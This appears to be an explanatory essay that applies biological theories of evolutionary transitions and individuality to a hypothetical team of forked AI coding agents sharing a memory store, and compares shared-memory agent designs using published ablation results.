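# Can a Swarm of AI Agents with a Shared Memory Become One Evolutionary Individual?

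## What is an evolutionary transition, and what is a shared-memory agent collective?

An evolutionary transition in individuality, or "transition" for short, is a change in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Animals arose this way from single cells that lived and divided on their own. A cell in a dog now has descendants in the next generation of dogs only if the dog has puppies. Biologists use the same idea to explain how genes came together in genomes, how unrelated microbes merged into complex cells, and how some insects came to live in colonies where most members never breed.

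An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts through software tools. A shared-memory agent collective consists of several copies of one agent and a memory outside the model that all the copies read and write while they run. Engineers build such collectives to finish large programming jobs sooner, for example. The collectives look a little like the early stages of some biological transitions, because their members descend from one ancestor, work together and draw on a common resource. How much this similarity matters depends on what biologists mean by a transition.

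### Natural selection and its units

An evolutionary transition changes what natural selection acts on, so the theory starts from selection. The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. These variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three principles hold, the population evolves. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later used the term "Darwinian population" for a set of things that vary, reproduce with inheritance and differ in reproductive success because of what they inherit.

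The principles are very general and specify no mechanism of inheritance. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes, other material in the cell or culture. The principles don't require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria in a surplus of nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Even molecules outside cells can evolve. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules, supplied with a copying enzyme and raw materials, evolved resistance to a chemical that slows copying. Without the chemical, both the resistant and original types doubled every minute, but with it the resistant type doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1.

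Lewontin also noted that the three principles still describe selection if the word "individual" is replaced with "population", "species" or "community". Selection can therefore act at two levels at once, and in opposite directions. In the mould *Aspergillus*, one variant of the material outside the nucleus multiplies at the expense of the normal kind inside a mould, but a mould with only the variant dies. For agents, lower-level selection acts among the agents inside a collective, and collective-level selection acts among whole collectives. The logic shows only that selection above the individual could happen. In 1970 Lewontin found almost no direct evidence that it did, and he thought it remarkable that biologists accepted the idea so readily.

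### The major transitions

Lewontin's principles apply to units that already exist. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry asked how new kinds of unit arose, and listed eight changes in how life stores and passes on information. Only some of these changes also produced a new kind of individual. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015), Szathmáry repeats the biologist David Queller's remark that the 1995 book was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation, and defends combining them. Many later biologists have preferred to study only the changes in individuality. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* explains that this narrower approach includes only events in which formerly independent units gave rise to a new unit of selection. West, Fisher and colleagues take this approach in *Major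 evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2015) and leave out the genetic code, sex and language.

| Change on the 1995 list | A transition in individuality? |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to populations of molecules in compartments | Yes: the first protocells |
| Independent replicators to chromosomes | Yes: the genome |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme to DNA genes and protein enzymes | No: a change in how life stores information |
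| Simple (prokaryotic) cells to complex (eukaryotic) cells | Yes |
| Asexual clones to sexual populations | No |
| Single-celled organisms to animals, plants and fungi | Yes |
| Solitary animals to colonies with non-breeding castes | Yes, in some species |
| Primate societies to human societies with language | Disputed |

The last row is the most relevant to agents that communicate in text. West and colleagues place humans among the groups that have not made a transition. Szathmáry keeps societies with language on his revised list because he considers language a new system of inheritance that supports large-scale cooperation among people who are not kin. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* takes the middle position that human cooperation has at least some of the features of a transition. Biologists disagree even about humans, the species they know best, so a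 quick answer for software is unlikely.

Queller also divided transitions into two kinds according to who joins whom. Fraternal transitions join relatives of one kind, such as the cells that stayed together after dividing and became animals. Egalitarian transitions join unlike partners, and *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* gives the eukaryotic cell, which combined two unrelated lineages of microbe, as the standard example. Relatives gain first from numbers and only later divide the work, while unlike partners bring different abilities from the start. According to Szathmáry, kinship is the main check on conflict in fraternal transitions, and fairness in reproduction is the main check in egalitarian ones. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) adds a possibility that biologists have discussed less, in which a lineage generates a new component internally and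 then passes it on as part of a larger whole.

West and colleagues break a transition into two stages. In the first, individuals form a cooperative group. In the second, the group turns into an integrated individual as its members take on different tasks, become too specialised to manage alone, and communicate to coordinate the group's behaviour. The border between the stages can be blurred, but among members of one species, division of labour should evolve only after groups have formed. The advantages of having many cell types may therefore not explain why cells first clumped together. West and colleagues consider the first stage fairly well understood and the second poorly understood.

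An evolutionary transition has happened when the members of a group can reproduce only as part of it and conflict among them is negligible. Cooperation alone is not enough. Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* gather into a fruiting body in harsh conditions, which helps them disperse, but they can also live for many generations without forming one, and cheats arise that exploit the others. West and colleagues classify this as cooperation that has stopped short of a transition. Extreme self-sacrifice is not enough either, since some bacteria burst and die to release substances that hold back competitors, yet nobody considers them parts of a larger organism. By this standard, twenty agents that finish a job together have reached at most the first stage of a transition.

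### Agents, forks and stores

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts. The agents discussed here have two parts, a large language model and a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that assembles the model's input, runs tools for it, tracks the state of the work and calls the model again until the task is complete.

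A model's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training. They normally stay fixed while the model runs, so many agents can use the same weights at once. The *context* is the text the model receives at each call: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. An *agent* is a running model together with its instructions, tools and working record. Two agents with the same weights can behave quite differently, largely because of differences in their contexts, their tools and the outside memory they can reach.

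A *fork* is a copy of an agent that starts with the parent's accumulated memory and then runs separately. Several commercial coding agents support forks. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a fork in Anthropic's Claude Code inherits the whole conversation and the parent's standing instructions, tools and model. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes much the same arrangement for Alibaba's coding agent. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) shows from the program code that OpenAI's Codex takes a snapshot of the parent's history and gives it to a child, which then runs independently.

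Unlike a fork, an ordinary subagent, which the main agent starts for a single task, doesn't inherit what its parent learned while working. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes it as an isolated instance with its own context window, which takes a task and returns only the result. Usage varies, however, and *Mosaic* (2026) applies the word "forking" to these fresh helpers. The distinction matters for an evolutionary argument because a fresh helper has little in common with the agent that started it beyond the weights and its instructions.

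Forking copies memory once. Each fork then adds to its own context, and what it learns reaches other forks only if there is a separate channel to carry it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes a strict version for operating systems. Several branches start from one frozen state, each writes its changes to a private layer, and no branch can observe another. The first branch to succeed applies its changes to the parent, and the system discards the other branches. Claude Code and Qwen's agent let forks share a cache, but this only saves money. The cache holds computation already done on the text the forks have in common and does not pass one fork's later discoveries to the rest.

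A *shared store* is a memory outside the model that several agents read and write while they run. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for privacy in multi-user systems, separates three arrangements. With private memory, each agent keeps notes that only it can read. With shared memory, all agents read and write one store. Hybrid memory gives each agent both. A *collective* is a set of forks and the store they share. Its memory is hybrid in *PiSAs*' terms, because each fork also keeps its own context.

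The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes how early systems gave each agent an isolated memory and let the agents exchange messages, which led to duplicated work and heavy communication. Later systems put plans and findings in a central store, and then had to deal with clutter and with agents overwriting one another's entries. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two designs. Separate memories diverge unless they are synchronised, while a shared memory makes knowledge easy to reuse but exposes agents to stale or inconsistent entries. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial service that tries to contain such problems across fleets of agents by recording where each entry came from, who may read it and which version is current.

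*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which some agents needed a value that a partner had to write to a shared store. When the experimenters made the store private and changed nothing else, joint success fell to zero. The agents used the private store more than they had used the shared one, because they kept checking for a partner's value that never appeared. They averaged 6.2 store operations each, against 5.0 with the shared store, in one implementation of the experiment, and 8.5 against 5.3 in the other.

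A shared store also doesn't help an agent that never checks it again. Every agent that depended on a partner checked the store at the start, when it was still empty. With one added clause, 99 of 100 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked again after the partner had written, as did 97 of 100 in the second implementation. Without the clause, none did in either implementation. These agents needed each other to complete a task, which is fairly tight cooperation. A transition would require them to need each other to reproduce, and the experiment did not involve reproduction.

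### Twenty forks and one store

In a hypothetical case, a software company has one coding agent that has worked on a large program for some weeks and built up a long working record. On Monday an operator forks it into twenty agents that run on the same weights and begin with the same record. Each fork then adds its own work to its own context, but all of them also read and write one live store. If a fork finds out why a test fails intermittently, it leaves a note in the store, and any other fork that looks there can use the note the same afternoon. On Friday the operator shuts the forks down and archives the store, and the next Monday starts a new team of twenty from the archive. Anything a fork noticed but never wrote down is lost with its context.

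In Queller's terms, the forks are as fraternal as units can be, since they come from one parent and start out identical. The store is harder to classify because it is nothing like a fork, yet the forks wrote it, so it did not come from an unrelated lineage. The closest possibility biologists have described is perhaps the autogenic one, in which a lineage produces its own new component.

Researchers have already applied the theory of transitions to AI, though mostly to other candidates. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that if AI follows the path of earlier transitions, it will become a society of many agents and people rather than one giant mind. A group including researchers from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the centre. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary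 Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* presents Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg's admittedly speculative proposal that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. That would be an egalitarian transition, and in the example it would include the operator. A team of forks with a common store is a narrower candidate, and applying the theory to it is an inference from biology rather than a published finding.

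At least four things in the example could be the individual. The most obvious is a single fork, since it has its own context and an operator can copy it. As described, though, no fork leaves offspring. If the operator replaced the least productive fork on Wednesday with a copy of the most productive, the forks would begin to form a Darwinian population, provided the copy inherited whatever made its parent productive.

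The team does the work, but it breaks up every Friday. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, point out that when the members of a biological group regularly separate and form new associations, as in many bacterial films, they leave no joint lineage traceable across generations. The twenty forks have even less continuity, because they end instead of regrouping. If the old team has a descendant, the archive links the two.

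That makes the store a serious candidate, because nothing else the team has made lasts from one week to the next. But the store cannot do anything by itself. Wilmsen and Kost have a separate category for biological units that form lineages but rely on others for their working machinery, such as viruses and plasmids (small rings of DNA that live inside bacteria). An archived store would fit better in that category than among organisms.

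The last candidate is the lineage of teams that the archives link from week to week. Biologists usually treat a lineage as a succession of individuals, not as an individual itself, just as a line of dogs is not a dog. Lewontin's second principle also requires units that reproduce at different rates, but the company has only one lineage, and each team in it produces exactly one successor, so the rates don't differ. Selection among teams could begin only if the company kept several stores and some gave rise to more new teams than others.

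## What makes a colony one individual rather than a group?

Several things in the twenty-fork team could be the individual, and the same is true of some animals. Siphonophores, which are relatives of jellyfish and corals, are made up of many small bodies joined together. The best known is the Portuguese man of war. Some other species grow more than 30 metres long, according to *Improved phylogenetic resolution within Siphonophora (Cnidaria) with implications for trait evolution*. Siphonophores have interested zoologists since the nineteenth century, partly because it is hard to say whether each one is a single animal or a colony of hundreds.

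### How a siphonophore grows and lives

Every siphonophore starts as a single fertilised egg. The embryo develops into one body, which then forms one or two growth zones. These bud off further bodies, called zooids, which are genetically identical and stay attached. *Stem cells in Nanomia bijuga (Siphonophora)* explains that animal colonies arise when bodies reproduce asexually without separating. Budding therefore adds a new part to a siphonophore, whereas in a solitary relative it would produce an offspring. Most of the budding happens in the growth zones and in a consistent order, so the zooids form precise repeating patterns along a stem.

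The zooids specialise in different tasks. *Nanomia bijuga* has a gas-filled float at the front, then a stretch of stem with swimming bells, then a stretch with repeated groups of other zooids. *Global Diversity and Review of Siphonophorae (Cnidaria: Hydrozoa)* describes how coordinated pumping by the bells drives the whole animal forward. Feeding zooids catch and digest prey, and others carry the gonads. *Morphology and development of the Portuguese man of war, Physalia physalis* reports that all the gonads in a Portuguese man of war are of the same sex, so the whole colony is either male or female.

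Zooids function much like organs but have a different evolutionary origin. *Evolution of Gene Expression across Species and Specialized Zooids in Siphonophora* points out that each zooid is homologous to a free-living polyp or medusa, the two usual body forms of jellyfish and their relatives. A swimming bell and a free-swimming jellyfish are versions of the same ancestral body, while a human liver has no such free-living relative. Zooids also have many cells, cell types of their own and regions with different functions.

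The zooids have nevertheless lost their independence. They share one gut cavity, which carries food to the whole colony, and *Siphonophore genome structure and the evolution of functional specialization* describes them as highly integrated physiologically. The polyps of a man of war cannot survive apart, according to the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin (2019). Each new colony starts from a single egg. Only the gonads produce the next generation, so a swimming bell can spread its genes only by helping the colony breed.

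A siphonophore develops from one cell, divides labour among its parts, keeps them together and reproduces as a whole. Biologists disagree about which of these properties make it an individual. *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (Clarke, 2013) found at least fifteen definitions of a biological individual in the literature and showed that they don't all apply to the same things.

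How biologists define an individual affects what they count. Female aphids clone themselves all summer and reproduce sexually once, at the end of the season. If an individual is everything that grows from one fertilised egg, all the insects in a clone count as one individual, but if it is whatever grows from a single cell, each insect counts separately. Clarke imagines a clone in which every insect carries the same version of a gene in spring, but 80% carry a fitter mutant version by autumn. A biologist who counts only clones would miss this selection among the insects and wrongly expect the old version to dominate next year's clones.

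### Reproducing as a whole

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, asks whether a herd of buffalo that grows and splits in two has reproduced, or whether only the buffalo have. He shows that either answer needs defending. Anyone who says that only the buffalo reproduced has to explain why a human birth isn't merely the reproduction of cells. He also names three features that separate real reproduction by a group from growth or mere splitting. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, presents these features in a simpler form and scores each as 0, ½ or 1.

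The first is the bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows to one cell or a few. Growth restarts from there, so a small mutation at that stage can affect everything that develops later. A bottleneck also makes the parts of the new body genetically similar, which leaves little variation within the body for selection to act on. An aspen that sends up a new trunk from its roots has only a partial bottleneck, because the new growth begins from more than one cell.

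The second feature is a germ line or some other specialisation in reproduction. In mammals, only a small proportion of cells can give rise to a new animal. A skin cell that divides faster than its neighbours gains no lasting advantage, because its descendants die with the body. The third feature is overall integration, including division of labour, which distinguishes a beehive from a school of fish. Groups with all three features also restrict the evolution of their parts, which Godfrey-Smith describes as partly "de-Darwinized". The cells in a human body still vary and divide, but their competition has little effect on later generations of humans.

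The three scales apply only to things made of parts that can reproduce largely on their own. They don't help much with genes and viruses, which are "scaffolded reproducers" that multiply with the help of outside machinery. Reproduction also has to allow multiplication, so a caterpillar becoming a butterfly doesn't count. The caterpillar goes through a drastic narrowing as many of its cells die, but it can produce only one butterfly. If each member of a population could leave at most one successor, members could differ in fitness only while the population shrank.

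Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2013) consider these demands too restrictive. Their main case is the biofilm, a layer of bacteria, often of several species, that live together on a surface and exchange DNA. Biofilms have no reproductive bottleneck and score badly on Godfrey-Smith's account. But they have repeatable life cycles, and their interaction with the environment affects all their cells and genes together, so Ereshefsky and Pedroso think biofilms are good candidates for individuals. If they are right, a bottleneck is a common way to become an individual but not a requirement.

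### Cooperation without conflict

In *Beyond society* (2009), David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism by near-unanimous cooperation among its parts, and they don't require a bottleneck. The parts don't have to touch, be closely related, develop from a single cell or belong to the same species, and the organism doesn't need a separate germ line. By this definition, some insect colonies are organisms, and so are some partnerships between species.

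The reasoning is that an organism is a bundle of adaptations that serve one purpose, and that such a bundle can exist only where the parts work together and rarely work against each other. Cooperation and conflict are separate scales, however. Queller and Strassmann (2013), in *What is an organism?*, use them to sort living groups into four kinds:

- organisms, with high cooperation and low conflict
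- societies, with high cooperation and high conflict, such as human societies
- simple groups, with low cooperation and low conflict, such as an ordinary aphid clone
- competitors, with low cooperation and high conflict.

The scores depend on how the parts behave. Close kinship may explain why two insects don't fight, but it doesn't count as cooperation. So an aphid clone isn't an organism on this view, even though its members are as closely related as the zooids of a siphonophore. The aphids have no reason to compete, but they do very little for each other.

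Groups can become organisms in two ways. Honeybees started as societies and reduced the conflict within them. The cells of *Volvox*, an alga that forms small swimming colonies, were already clones with little conflict, and they added cooperation. Some conflict can remain in an organism. In *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, Strassmann and Queller (2007) list disputes that continue inside insect colonies over the ratio of males to females, which queen will head the colony, and workers' attempts to produce sons.

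### Where selection can act

Clarke argues that bottlenecks, germ lines and low conflict all keep selection from acting inside the body. A bottleneck reduces the differences among cells, and a germ line prevents most of the remaining differences from reaching the next generation. It matters little which of them a species has, as long as something prevents selection inside the body. Clarke calls anything with this effect a policing mechanism, although the term usually refers only to members of a group stopping each other from cheating, as worker bees do when they prevent other workers from having sons.

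Besides suppressing selection inside itself, an individual needs what Clarke calls a demarcation mechanism, which maintains or increases its capacity to undergo selection against others of its kind. Suppression alone isn't enough, as human muscle cells show. The organelles and genes of a muscle cell hardly compete with one another, but biologists don't count muscle cells when they study human evolution, because a muscle cell has lost its own ability to take part in selection.

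Sex is one such mechanism, because it makes offspring differ from one another. Boundaries are another. The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* forms colonies that spread over rocks. When two colonies meet, they may fuse and share blood vessels, or an immune reaction may destroy the connecting vessels and leave a barrier of scar tissue. Biologists think this reaction protects a colony from partners that would take more than their share of its reproduction. It also keeps the evolutionary fates of the two colonies separate.

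Clarke counts something as an individual if and only if it has both kinds of mechanism. This rules out the whole biosphere, because even if something suppressed all the conflict within it, there is no population of biospheres for it to compete in. Inheritance doesn't have to be genetic, which matters for forks because they have no genes. Aphids, for example, pass on strains of bacteria that affect how many young they have, so aphids with identical genes could still differ in ways that selection can act on.

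### Predicting its own future

All of these accounts start from evolution. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose a test that requires no knowledge of genes, membranes or reproduction. They treat an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future. An observer divides the world into a system and its environment, then measures how well the system's current state predicts its next one.

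The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty and a coin with two heads has none. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If S is the present state of the system, E the present state of the environment and S′ the next state of the system, Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

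- A* = I(S′; S), "organismal" individuality: how much the system's present state alone helps to predict its next one.
- A = I(S′; S | E), "colonial" individuality: how much the system's present state adds for an observer who already knows the environment.
- nC = I(S′; E | S), environmental determination: how much the environment adds for an observer who already knows the system.

A* and nC always add up to the total information that the system and the environment together give about the next state. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off shows how the measures differ. If the lamp never changes, A* and A are both one bit and nC is zero. Suppose instead that someone tosses a coin every minute and flips the switch if it lands heads. The lamp's present state alone is useless for predicting the next one, so A* falls to zero. But the lamp and the coin together predict it perfectly, so A and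 nC are each one bit. Now suppose the lamp copies a signal that almost never changes. A* is close to one bit again, but A is close to zero, because anyone who knows the signal learns nothing more from the lamp.

A high A* needs careful interpretation because, as the last case shows, stable surroundings can make a system predictable. Krakauer and colleagues don't regard this as a mere error, since organisms adapt partly by absorbing regularities from their environment. They also accept individuals that never replicate, which the other accounts would mostly exclude.

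The measures don't show where an individual ends. A* and A never fall when an observer moves part of the environment into the system, so the largest possible system always scores at least as well as any smaller one. Krakauer and colleagues say that finding exact boundaries would require a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule, under which a set of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts and any addition makes the prediction worse. Testing every possibility soon becomes laborious because, according to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, n variables can be split into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways.

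### Four groups compared

Three other groups help show how the criteria differ. A honeybee colony has a queen that lays the eggs and workers that mostly don't breed. The colony reproduces when a queen leaves with thousands of workers to start a new nest, though the new colony's later workers all have one mother. Unlike a siphonophore, a slime-mould fruiting body forms from cells that had been living apart. Up to hundreds of thousands of hungry *Dictyostelium* amoebae join into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and turns into an upright body that releases some of its cells as spores. A buffalo herd is a looser group whose members all feed and breed for themselves.

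| Criterion | Siphonophore | Honeybee colony | Slime-mould fruiting body | Buffalo herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey-Smith: bottleneck | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Godfrey-Smith: germ line | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Godfrey-Smith: integration | ½ to 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Queller and Strassmann: kind of group | Organism | Organism | Organism | Probably a simple group |
| Clarke: is selection inside suppressed? | Strongly | Mostly | Partly | Hardly |
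| Clarke: can selection act between wholes? | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Weakly |
| Krakauer and colleagues: self-prediction | Probably high | Probably high | Probably high while it lasts | Unclear |

Queller and Strassmann classify the first three groups, and Godfrey-Smith describes the slime mould and the herd in roughly the terms given here. The other entries are inferences from how each group lives. The last row is the least certain, because Krakauer and colleagues calculated their measures for a model of two interacting units with two states each, not for any animal.

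The siphonophore scores well on every row, though its score for integration is open to doubt. Godfrey-Smith groups the man of war, a siphonophore, with colonies that lack an elaborate division of labour and whose parts are loosely held together. Siphonophore specialists, however, report that these animals have the most specialised zooids of any colonial animal. A score near 1 seems fairer because the specialists' evidence is more detailed.

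Researchers disagree most sharply about the slime mould. Queller and Strassmann call it an organism that forms by aggregation, because they look at how well the cells work together once they have gathered. West and colleagues deny that it has made a transition, because they ask whether the cells can still do without each other.

The same disagreement arises over aphids. Queller and Strassmann count aphid clones with soldiers as organisms with disconnected parts. West and colleagues agree that these clones have negligible conflict but exclude them because the breeding aphids can manage without their defenders. West and colleagues' stricter test is more useful for studying transitions because it separates groups that cooperate well from groups whose members can no longer go back to living alone.

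Some disagreements arise because "individual" covers two ideas. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes organisms, which use energy to maintain themselves, from Darwinian individuals, which reproduce and undergo selection. A chromosome is a Darwinian individual but not an organism. A person and their gut microbes may together be an organism, but they don't reproduce as a unit, because a baby gets many of its microbes from food and surroundings rather than from its parents. Smith goes further and defines organisms by development and persistence, without reference to evolution. On her account, the man of war and the honeybee colony are also organisms.

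### Why individuality comes in degrees

Most of these authors accept that individuality comes in degrees, partly because there are intermediate cases. Clarke also gives a logical argument for this view. Germ lines and worker policing are complex adaptations of whole groups, so they must have evolved by selection among groups. If that selection could not start without such mechanisms, they could never have evolved.

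Treating individuality as a matter of degree removes the circularity. Clarke imagines single cells that mix freely and compete with one another, until a mutation makes one lineage slightly sticky and its cells begin to form clumps. The stickiness arose by accident, without selection among groups. Some of the differences in reproductive success are now between clumps, so selection can act weakly on them. If clumping is useful, selection can then favour changes that hold clumps together better, which strengthens selection among clumps. Over a long time, this feedback could build mechanisms far too complex to arise by chance.

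Clarke advises biologists to count individuals at every level where heritable differences in fitness are large enough to matter. In vertebrates they can usually ignore the cells. In a group halfway through a transition they must track both members and groups.

*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* treats individuality as a broad property with the organism as its most extreme form, but notes a dissent from the biologist Boomsma, who reserves the term "major transition" for changes that produce full organisms. *Contextual organismality* objects that a single score makes a group's standing look fixed when it can change with conditions. The same *Dictyostelium* cells, for example, are independent when fed and parts of one body when starved. A score for a group of agents could likewise hold for one kind of task and not for another.

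### Scoring the twenty forks

The team of forks comes closest to passing Queller and Strassmann's test. It easily meets the requirement for low conflict, because no fork in the example can leave offspring or gain anything at the others' expense. The forks also cooperate, but only modestly. A note about a faulty test may save another fork an afternoon of work, yet any fork could probably do the whole job alone, given enough time. Without the shared store, the forks would resemble an ordinary aphid clone, whose members are alike and have little conflict but do little to help each other. The store adds cooperation, which moves the team part of the way from a simple group towards an organism, as it did for *Volvox*.

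The teams score unevenly on Godfrey-Smith's scales. The first team has a perfect bottleneck, because all twenty forks start from one agent's record and inherit any mistake in it. The second team's forks also start out alike, but they start from an archive to which all twenty earlier forks contributed, so the store never narrows. The team has no germ line, since no fork has a special part in producing the next team. Its integration is perhaps ½. The more basic failure is that the company replaces teams without multiplying them, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly without adding another insect.

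The team meets the half of Clarke's definition that concerns selection within the individual, but only because the operator never copies a successful fork, so nothing inside the team reproduces and selection has nothing to act on. It fails the other half for the same reason the biosphere does, because there are no other teams it could be selected against. If the company ran many competing teams, the operator's rules might supply the missing mechanism. Clarke leaves open whether such mechanisms must lie inside the individual, but she suggests that mechanisms in the environment may be enough, especially early in a transition, if they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable.

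Krakauer and colleagues' criterion cannot yet be applied to this team, because that would require a record of the team's states over many steps and a decision about what counts as a state. If each of the twenty forks, the store and the operator is a separate variable, there are 4,194,302 ways to divide them into system and environment. The program the forks are working on changes slowly and every fork reads it, so a team could look highly predictable for the same reason as the lamp that copies a steady signal. A high A* would therefore mean little unless A, which allows for what the environment already explains, was also high.

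## Is a shared memory more like a genome, a nervous system or a common resource?

The shared store lets the twenty forks help one another, but its role in evolution is less clear. It can be compared to at least three things in biology, and each comparison has different implications for whether the team could become an individual.

If the store works like a genome, its main role is to be copied into new teams. A team that starts with careful notes on testing should then test carefully too, and should differ from teams that start with other archives. If the store works like a nervous system, it coordinates the forks while they run. An ant's pheromone trail may be a closer match than a nervous system, because ants leave marks in their surroundings for other ants to follow, and the scent fades once they stop renewing it. The company could delete such a store once the forks finish and lose nothing.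 If the store works like a common resource, such as a footpath that walkers keep clear, any fork can benefit from it, including one that never writes a note.

An experimenter could test the genome analogy by copying the shared memory into a new collective, and the nervous system analogy by cutting off the agents' access to it while they work. To test the common resource analogy, they could compare agents that only read the memory with agents that also write to it.

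### How shared stores work

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenKAGE*, describe one design in detail. Groups of three agents play the video game Minecraft, in which players dig, build and fight to survive. Each agent has its own separate copy of the game world, so the agents cannot meet or trade and can exchange only knowledge. They start with empty stores and set their own goals. A game day goes as follows:

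1. In the morning, the agent chooses a goal, and a search brings it relevant entries from its own notes and the shared store.
2. During the day, the agent acts by writing and running short programs.
3. At dawn, the game pauses while the agent reviews the day. It puts personal details, such as the location of its camp, in a private layer and general lessons in a shareable one. It also writes or revises "skills", which are programs it can use again.
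4. New skills reach the other agents at once. Every second day, a component called the aggregator merges the written lessons into the shared store and clears the agents' separate copies of them.

The aggregator combines lessons that mean the same thing and records when several agents have confirmed one. If two lessons conflict, it checks whether they apply under different conditions, such as day and night, and otherwise corrects the wrong one. But only a skill's author can revise or withdraw it, and other agents run it exactly as written. This control over who may write is one possible starting point for a germ line.

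The system converts the agent's goal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds entries with similar numbers, and follows their links to related entries. The weight of a link is proportional to e^(z/τ) × s^(1/τ), where z measures how relevant the link is, s counts how often past searches have used the entry it leads to, and τ controls how strongly the search prefers high scores. When τ is 1, an entry with a count of eight gets eight times the weight of an equally relevant entry with a count of one. Ant trails also grow stronger with use, but they fade when ants stop using them, whereas these counts never fall. The counts also don't measure whether an entry helped, so a popular entry could become more popular without being useful.

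*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMA-Mem, a memory with three kinds of entry: full records of past tasks, general procedures drawn from those records, and a "transactive memory" of which agents are good at what and which teams suit which tasks. An agent first looks for a suitable procedure and searches the task records only if it finds none. The search scores each entry by adding its relevance to its past success. In the main version, the system reviews its records after every five tasks, groups the ones with similar lessons, and writes a new procedure if at least two successful tasks support it.

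Other designs leave more to the agents. *CORAL* (2026) describes a store of ordinary files linked to each agent's separate workspace. Any agent can read, add and reorganise files, and the agents coordinate mainly through them instead of sending messages. Agents may also forget to consult the store or contribute to it. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a store whose entries the system can add, replace, remove or leave alone. In the reported results, this kind of editing worked better than continual accumulation, and agents did better when the system condensed each local set of experiences before sharing it.

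### What happens without sharing

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Yuan and colleagues removed sharing from their Minecraft groups, and Wu and colleagues gave each agent a private memory instead of a shared one.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison in *Group-Evolving Agents*, using coding agents that modify their own harnesses. In each round, two parent agents pool their past code changes, attempts at unsolved problems, logs and results. Each parent then uses the pool to produce a modified version of itself. In the comparison system, a single parent learns only from its own history. Weng and colleagues ran that system for twice as many rounds so that both systems produced a similar number of agents.

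| Test | With sharing | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft: agents out of 30 that obtained obsidian, a hard rock | 6 | 2 |
| Minecraft: agents out of 30 that reached the Nether, a dangerous second world | 4 | 1 |
| Minecraft: deaths per agent | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| LLMA-Mem: average score over a series of coding tasks | 48.62 | 49.43 |
| Self-modifying agents: SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 71.0% | 56.7% |
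| Self-modifying agents: Polyglot, a test in several programming languages | 88.3% | 68.3% |

The Minecraft results favour sharing, but the numbers are small. The six agents that obtained obsidian came from only four of the ten groups, and Yuan and colleagues caution that ten runs per condition cannot show which component the milestones depend on. The self-modifying agents show a much larger gain, but the two versions also differed in how many parents they used per round, so sharing may not explain all of it.

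LLMA-Mem did slightly better with private memories. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' different roles, since a procedure that suits an agent planning the work can mislead one fixing errors. A hybrid memory, with private task records and shared procedures, scored 46.92, below the 48.01 that the same model scored with no memory. A shared store can therefore fail to help a team whose members do different jobs, though these figures come from one model and one kind of task and don't show that private memory is better in general.

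How a system edits the store also matters. When Yuan and colleagues shared every lesson word for word, without merging, no agent obtained obsidian, and only 14 of 30 made a diamond pickaxe. Without sharing, 21 agents reached diamond tools. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the unedited store filled the agents' contexts with repeated accounts of the same failure, leaving little room for the rule that would prevent it.

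### Which comparison fits best?

The common resource fits the Minecraft results best. Agents in separate worlds have nothing to coordinate, so any benefit has to come from using one another's experience. By day 30, each agent could use about 132 skills, of which it had written about 44. Between 62% and 65% of the skills that agents ran were ones another agent had written. If the agents had chosen at random from the library, the figure would have been about 67%, so they seem to have had little preference for their own skills.

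In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that pooled their experience reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while a lone agent needed 500 questions to match them. The total amount of experience was the same, but each agent in the group did only a tenth of the trial and error.

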